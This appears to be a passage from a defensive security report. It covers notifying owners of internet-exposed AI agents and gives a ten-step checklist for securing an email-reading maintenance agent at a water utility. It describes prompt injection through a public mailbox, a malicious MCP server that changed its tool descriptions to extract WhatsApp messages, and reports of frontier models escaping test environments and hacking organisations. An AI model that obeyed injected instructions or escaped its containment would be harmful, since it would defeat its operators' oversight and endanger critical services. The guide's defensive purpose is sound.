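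General warnings from governments usually lack all three. The advisory that US agencies updated shortly before the July 2026 water attacks gave operators instructions, but it couldn't alert a particular utility to a modem that a contractor had left connected to its pumps.

### Who could do this for agents

Official advice about agents has so far been general. The guidance from six cyber security agencies, for example, addresses every organisation that uses agents rather than the owners of particular exposed systems. No study covered here measures whether that guidance, or any other warning about agents, reduced exposure. Censys's count of OpenClaw pages may have declined slightly after March 2026, but no evidence links any decline to a warning.

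OpenClaw's developers can warn owners more easily than most vendors can, because the program already sends its owner messages through a chat app. A future version could check whether its control page is reachable from the internet and alert the owner if it is, though only people who install the update would benefit. An outside researcher shouldn't use the same channel, because leaving a message through somebody's open control page means entering their system.

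When an agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company knows who the customer is and can block a single port without shutting down the machine. This would be a milder quarantine than the one Çetin and colleagues studied, and it would keep strangers out while the owner decides what to do.

Home internet providers could do the same for exposed Ollama servers, because many are on home connections. The devices in the quarantine study were similar, since they were also home systems that responded to requests from strangers. Like the customer with the security camera, some Ollama owners will refuse to close the port because they use the server when they are away. For them, a notice would have to explain how to set up a private tunnel or require a login.

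MCP servers have no single vendor, and the maintainers of the standard don't know who runs them. Companies that make agent software could have it warn users before connecting to a server with no login, as browsers do for certificate problems. Deployers would then have a reason to add a login. The warning would need an exception for servers that are public on purpose, and it would not stop an attacker, who can connect with other software. Some hosts and deployers could fix many servers at once, and contacting a single party may be enough to fix the 319 civic servers that Censys found.

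Speed matters more for MCP servers than for websites, because many disappear within days and a letter would often arrive too late.

Closing the exposed page may also not be enough. If a stranger could read an agent's configuration file, the owner has to replace every key in it, and the trial with Mirai suggests that few people will complete a list of several steps. A later scan would count the agent as fixed even if the stolen keys still worked. The companies that issued the keys could help by revoking any they know have leaked, without waiting for the owner to act.

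### How to find out whether a warning works

A host or provider could easily measure the effect of its own warnings. Suppose a hosting company finds 1,000 customers with exposed agents. It warns a random half immediately. Two weeks later, just before warning the rest, it compares how many customers in each half have closed the exposure. If 40% of the warned half and 30% of the unwarned half have done so, the estimated effect of the warning is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

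The delay leaves the second half exposed for two weeks without knowing it. Stock and colleagues and Li's team also waited until the end to tell their control groups about the flaws. A company whose staff can't handle 1,000 cases at once has to make some customers wait anyway, and choosing them at random adds no further delay. It could still first warn customers with the most dangerous cases, such as agents with open control pages, and leave those cases out of the comparison.

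## Configuring an agent for a sensitive system and checking the result

Suppose a water utility with a dozen employees wants an agent to help with maintenance. Residents, contractors and staff write to a shared mailbox about leaks, noisy pumps and broken meters. The agent would read these emails, look up the equipment in a records database and draft work orders for the repair crew.

The utility may not need an agent. A web form that asks for the location and the fault might be enough, and nobody could manipulate it by email. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, advises operators to check whether an established tool would meet their needs before they add AI to *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise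 using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drafting work orders can stay within that limit if a person reviews them and the agent has access to little else.

The utility should go through the ten steps below on a test copy with invented records before connecting the real ones. Most of the tests attempt something that should fail. A failed attempt is convincing only if the same attempt succeeds where it is allowed, because a connection can also fail when the target machine is switched off.

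### 1. Decide what the agent must never reach

The agent must never have access to the pumps, valves and chemical dosing equipment, or to the network that controls them. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. Deciding that an email about discoloured water can wait is also a safety decision, because the email may be the first sign of an emergency. The agent therefore doesn't rank work orders by urgency, and an employee still reads the inbox.

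The records database may also hold network diagrams and equipment inventories, which CISA lists among the data most valuable to attackers, so the utility gives the agent a copy of only the maintenance tables. If the agent needs readings such as pump hours, the control network should send them out to that copy, so that the agent needs no connection into that network. The copy will be less current than the original. If it is updated nightly, for example, it won't show that a pump failed this morning.

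The separation often fails because a forgotten computer is connected to both networks. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that much of the equipment affected in the 2026 water attacks was not separated from other parts of the network. Any traffic in the firewall's records between the agent's machine and the control network is a sign of trouble.

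To test the separation, an engineer connects a spare laptop hosting a simple web page to the control network, then tries to open the page from the agent's machine and from a control room computer. The page must open only on the control room computer. The engineer uses a laptop instead of a live controller because some older controllers stop working when they receive unexpected traffic.

### 2. Keep it off public addresses

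Neither the agent nor its tool servers need a public address, because the agent can fetch email from the mail server and employees in the field can connect through a private tunnel. Somebody has to set up the tunnel on every phone, and a contractor who finds this inconvenient may forward a public port as a temporary fix and forget about it. The signs of this are a forwarding rule that nobody can explain, or visits from unfamiliar addresses in the server's log.

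Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a tool server on the agent's own machine connect directly to the agent's program. The server then has no network port to expose.

An employee has to run the test from outside the network, using a phone with Wi-Fi and the tunnel switched off. The employee tries each of the utility's public addresses, including those of any mobile modems, on the ports the agent's software uses. Every attempt must fail, while the same service answers from inside the network. The employee should check both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, since a router may block only one kind, and repeat the test at different times because some connections are not always on. A specialist can check more thoroughly, and a small utility may not have to pay for one. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes a new group that helps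 rural utilities find such resources.

### 3. Require a login on every tool server

The utility has three tool servers, for the mailbox, the records and the work orders. Each needs a login even on a private network, because otherwise an infected office computer could call it. The utility then has to maintain a login system, and the agent stops working whenever that system fails.

Relying on the MCP standard to secure a server is a common mistake, because the standard leaves logins optional. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that even servers with a login often don't distinguish between callers who may read data and those who may change it. Log entries with no caller listed are a sign that a login is missing.

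The Model Context Protocol specification defines how a server that uses OAuth should refuse a request, so a test can check for the exact status code. The server should return 401 if it doesn't accept the credential and 403 if the credential is valid but lacks permission.

| Test request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| No credential | Refused, 401 |
| Expired token | Refused, 401 |
| Valid token issued for a different server | Refused, 401 |
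| Valid read-only token, used to create a work order | Refused, 403 |
| Valid token, used for a permitted task | Succeeds |

Each request should try to run a tool, since some servers show their list of tools to anyone. A server that uses a fixed key may return other codes, but it must still refuse the request.

The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between requests gives the agent a reference, such as a draft number. A badly written server treats anyone who knows the number as the draft's owner. A tester can also check for this flaw by logging in with a second account that has no right to the draft, requesting it by number, and confirming that the server refuses.

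### 4. Give the agent its own short-lived, narrow credentials

It is safer to give the agent a separate identity that can read one mailbox, read the maintenance tables and create drafts, with tokens that expire after an hour. Giving it the maintenance manager's password is the quickest way to get it working, but the agent can then do everything the manager can, and the logs record its actions under the manager's name.

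An agent can also end up with excessive permissions that nobody chose. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, if a tool server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the agent's software requests every permission the server advertises. The person who installs the agent should start with read-only access and add a permission only when a necessary task fails without it. The NSA describes a GitHub tool server that had access to all of a user's repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private material into public repositories.

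A failed renewal of a short-lived token can stop the agent overnight. If an old database accepts only a fixed password, the password should be stored on the records server, where the agent can't read it, and should belong to an account that can only read the copied tables.

Warning signs include keys with no expiry and permissions containing an asterisk, such as `files:*`. To test the limits, a tester uses the agent's credential to request the billing table and the manager's mailbox. Both requests must fail, and a request for a maintenance table must succeed. The tester also saves a token and tries it again after it should have expired.

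### 5. Separate reading from acting

Anyone can write to the maintenance mailbox, so any email in it could contain a prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for agents, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the utility, the reader turns each email into a short form with a location, an equipment number and a type of fault from a fixed list. It can't query the database or create anything. A second agent, which never sees the email, uses the form to look up the equipment and draft the work order.

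An attacker could still cause a false work order, but couldn't use the email to make the reader search the records. However, unusual emails won't fit the form, so an employee has to handle them.

This separation tends to weaken when somebody adds a free-text box to give the crew all the details, because the box can carry an injected instruction to the second agent. Long passages of text in the forms are a sign that the separation has weakened. It is safer to give the crew a link to the original email.

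A tester first tries to create a draft with the reader's credential, and the attempt must fail. The tester then emails a harmless instruction, such as a request to list every pump in the work order, and checks that the draft contains no such list. The first test is stronger evidence because its result doesn't depend on the language model.

### 6. Limit outbound connections

An attacker who tricks the agent into collecting data still needs a way to get the data out. The utility's firewall should let the agent's machine contact only the three tool servers, the login system and the company that supplies the language model.

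The Model Context Protocol guidance also recommends a proxy that checks where login-related requests go. To log in to a tool server, the agent's software follows web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply an internal address, such as that of the cloud metadata service, which holds temporary credentials.

The main drawback of a network allowlist is that each new tool or update may need a new entry. Someone in a hurry may allow a whole cloud provider, including storage that an attacker can rent. Entries that cover thousands of addresses suggest that the list is too broad. A month with no blocked attempts may mean the filter is off, because most software tries to contact its maker for updates.

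For the test, someone on the agent's machine tries to open a website that the utility owns but has not put on the list, first by name and then by IP address. Both attempts must fail, and the language model must still respond.

The firewall can't stop data from leaving through a permitted service. If the agent could send email, it could send records to an attacker, so it can read the mailbox but not send from it. The model's supplier also receives whatever the agent reads. CISA advises operators to specify in the contract how a supplier may store and use their data.

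### 7. Isolate it from the host

The agent should run in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value, under an account without administrator rights and with one working folder. The utility will then have another machine to update. The isolation often fails when somebody shares a folder from the host computer to make moving files easier. Any such folder will appear in the virtual machine's list of shared folders. To test the isolation, an employee puts a harmless file on the host, outside the working folder, and tries to read it from the agent's account. The attempt must fail, and a file in the working folder must open normally.

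Even AI companies have had trouble isolating their models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations. In October, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre advised AI developers to add monitoring from outside the test environment and not to rely only on other AI systems to restrain a model. The utility can apply the monitoring advice by recording the agent's connections at its firewall rather than on the agent's machine.

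The October guidance also says to use AI for adversarial testing of controls only where an unintended action couldn't harm critical systems. At the utility, a person should therefore run any test that involves the control network.

### 8. Reserve human approval for the few actions that matter

A supervisor approves each draft before it becomes a work order and a crew goes out. The agent can read emails and write drafts without approval. At 20 drafts a day and a minute each, the supervisor spends 20 minutes a day on approvals.

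People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. If the supervisor approves drafts within seconds, or hasn't rejected one for months, they have probably stopped reading. The approval page should show the original email beside the draft, since the draft may leave out the detail that reveals a mistake.

One test is to try to issue a work order with the agent's credential, which must fail. The other checks whether the supervisor catches errors. Once a month, a colleague inserts a draft with an obvious error, such as the wrong pumping station. If the supervisor approves it, the colleague cancels it before a crew leaves. A few successes don't prove much, because a supervisor who misses 45% of such errors would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time.

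### 9. Keep a log that the agent cannot change

The log should record which emails the agent read, each tool it used, the result, and who approved the work order. It should be kept on a machine where the agent doesn't have permission to write or delete. CISA recommends logging the agent under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

The utility can't assume that its tool servers do this. The NSA notes that many MCP servers log little or nothing. The utility also shouldn't depend on MCP's built-in logging feature, which the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the project, lists as deprecated in the July 2026 version.

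Logs take storage space and staff attention, and these would contain residents' names and addresses, so they need protection and a deletion date. Logs usually fail because nobody reads them, and an unnoticed gap of several days is a clear sign of this. To test the log, an employee picks a finished work order and uses only the log to find the email, the records the agent consulted and the person who approved it. The employee then looks for the refused requests from the earlier tests. If those are missing, a real attack would probably be missing too.

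### 10. Name an owner and an expiry date

One employee, with a deputy, is responsible for the agent and may switch it off without asking the supplier. The agent's access ends after 90 days unless the responsible employee renews it. A forgotten renewal will stop the agent, so the expiry date should fall on an ordinary working day.

This step fails when the agent's owner leaves or when the expiry date is recorded only in somebody's calendar. The utility can detect these failures by looking for owners who are no longer on the staff list and agents still running after their expiry dates. The login system should enforce the date. To test this, the utility creates an account that expires the next day and confirms that it stops working.

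The owner should also practise switching the agent off. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on new guidance for critical services, and the owner of an agent likewise needs to be able to stop it quickly. A token issued before the shutdown may keep working until it expires, so a colleague keeps trying one and notes when it fails. Staff then handle a day's emails by hand, because CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it is unavailable.

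### Which steps rest on measurements

Only three of the ten steps have much measured evidence behind them: those on public addresses (from the decoy systems), logins (from the scans of tool servers) and human approval (from the experiment with dangerous commands). None of these results shows how much following the step would reduce the utility's risk. The approval experiment also gives the utility a reason not to rely too heavily on the supervisor.

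The other seven steps rest on expert judgement. Neither CISA's 2025 guidance nor the six agencies' guidance on agents estimates how much any precaution helps, and no study covered here compares similar agents with and without these precautions. The reasoning behind some of the steps is still strong. For example, an agent without permission to read the billing table can't leak it, even if an attacker's email tricks the agent into trying.

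### What to recheck, and when

A system that passes every test on its first day can become unsafe without anyone deciding to change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to depend on the purchasing agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and uses the purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments.

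Tool servers can also change after a deployer has approved them. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious server to extract WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless instruction when it was installed and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so a check at installation would not have caught it. The utility can save a copy of each server's tool descriptions and suspend the server if they change. This won't detect a tool that changes its behavior but keeps the same description, which is one reason to also limit permissions and outbound connections.

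A deployer could also receive new login behaviour through a supplier's update. On the day the July version of MCP came out, Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was adding support for it across its Claude products.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Update to the agent's software or a tool server | All the login requests, the permission limits, the block on issuing orders, and the log |
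| New version of MCP | The same tests, plus the request for another account's draft |
| New language model | The email with a harmless instruction, and a comparison of new drafts with old ones |
| Change to a router, firewall or modem, or work by a contractor | The outside connection, the control network and the outbound limits |
| New login system | All the login requests, and an attempt to use the old credentials |
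| New tool or permission | The permission limits, the separation of reading from acting, and the outbound limits |
| Every month, even without a known change | The outside connection, a request without credentials, and the draft with a deliberate error |

Model Context Protocol (2026) ties credentials to the login system that issued them. After a change of login system, the old credentials should fail, and the agent's software has to register again with the new system.

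The utility can put most of the requests that should be refused into a short script, so that repeating them takes minutes. If any such request succeeds, the owner switches the agent off, corrects the setting and replaces any credential that the fault could have revealed. The owner then runs the whole set again, because the correction also changes the configuration.
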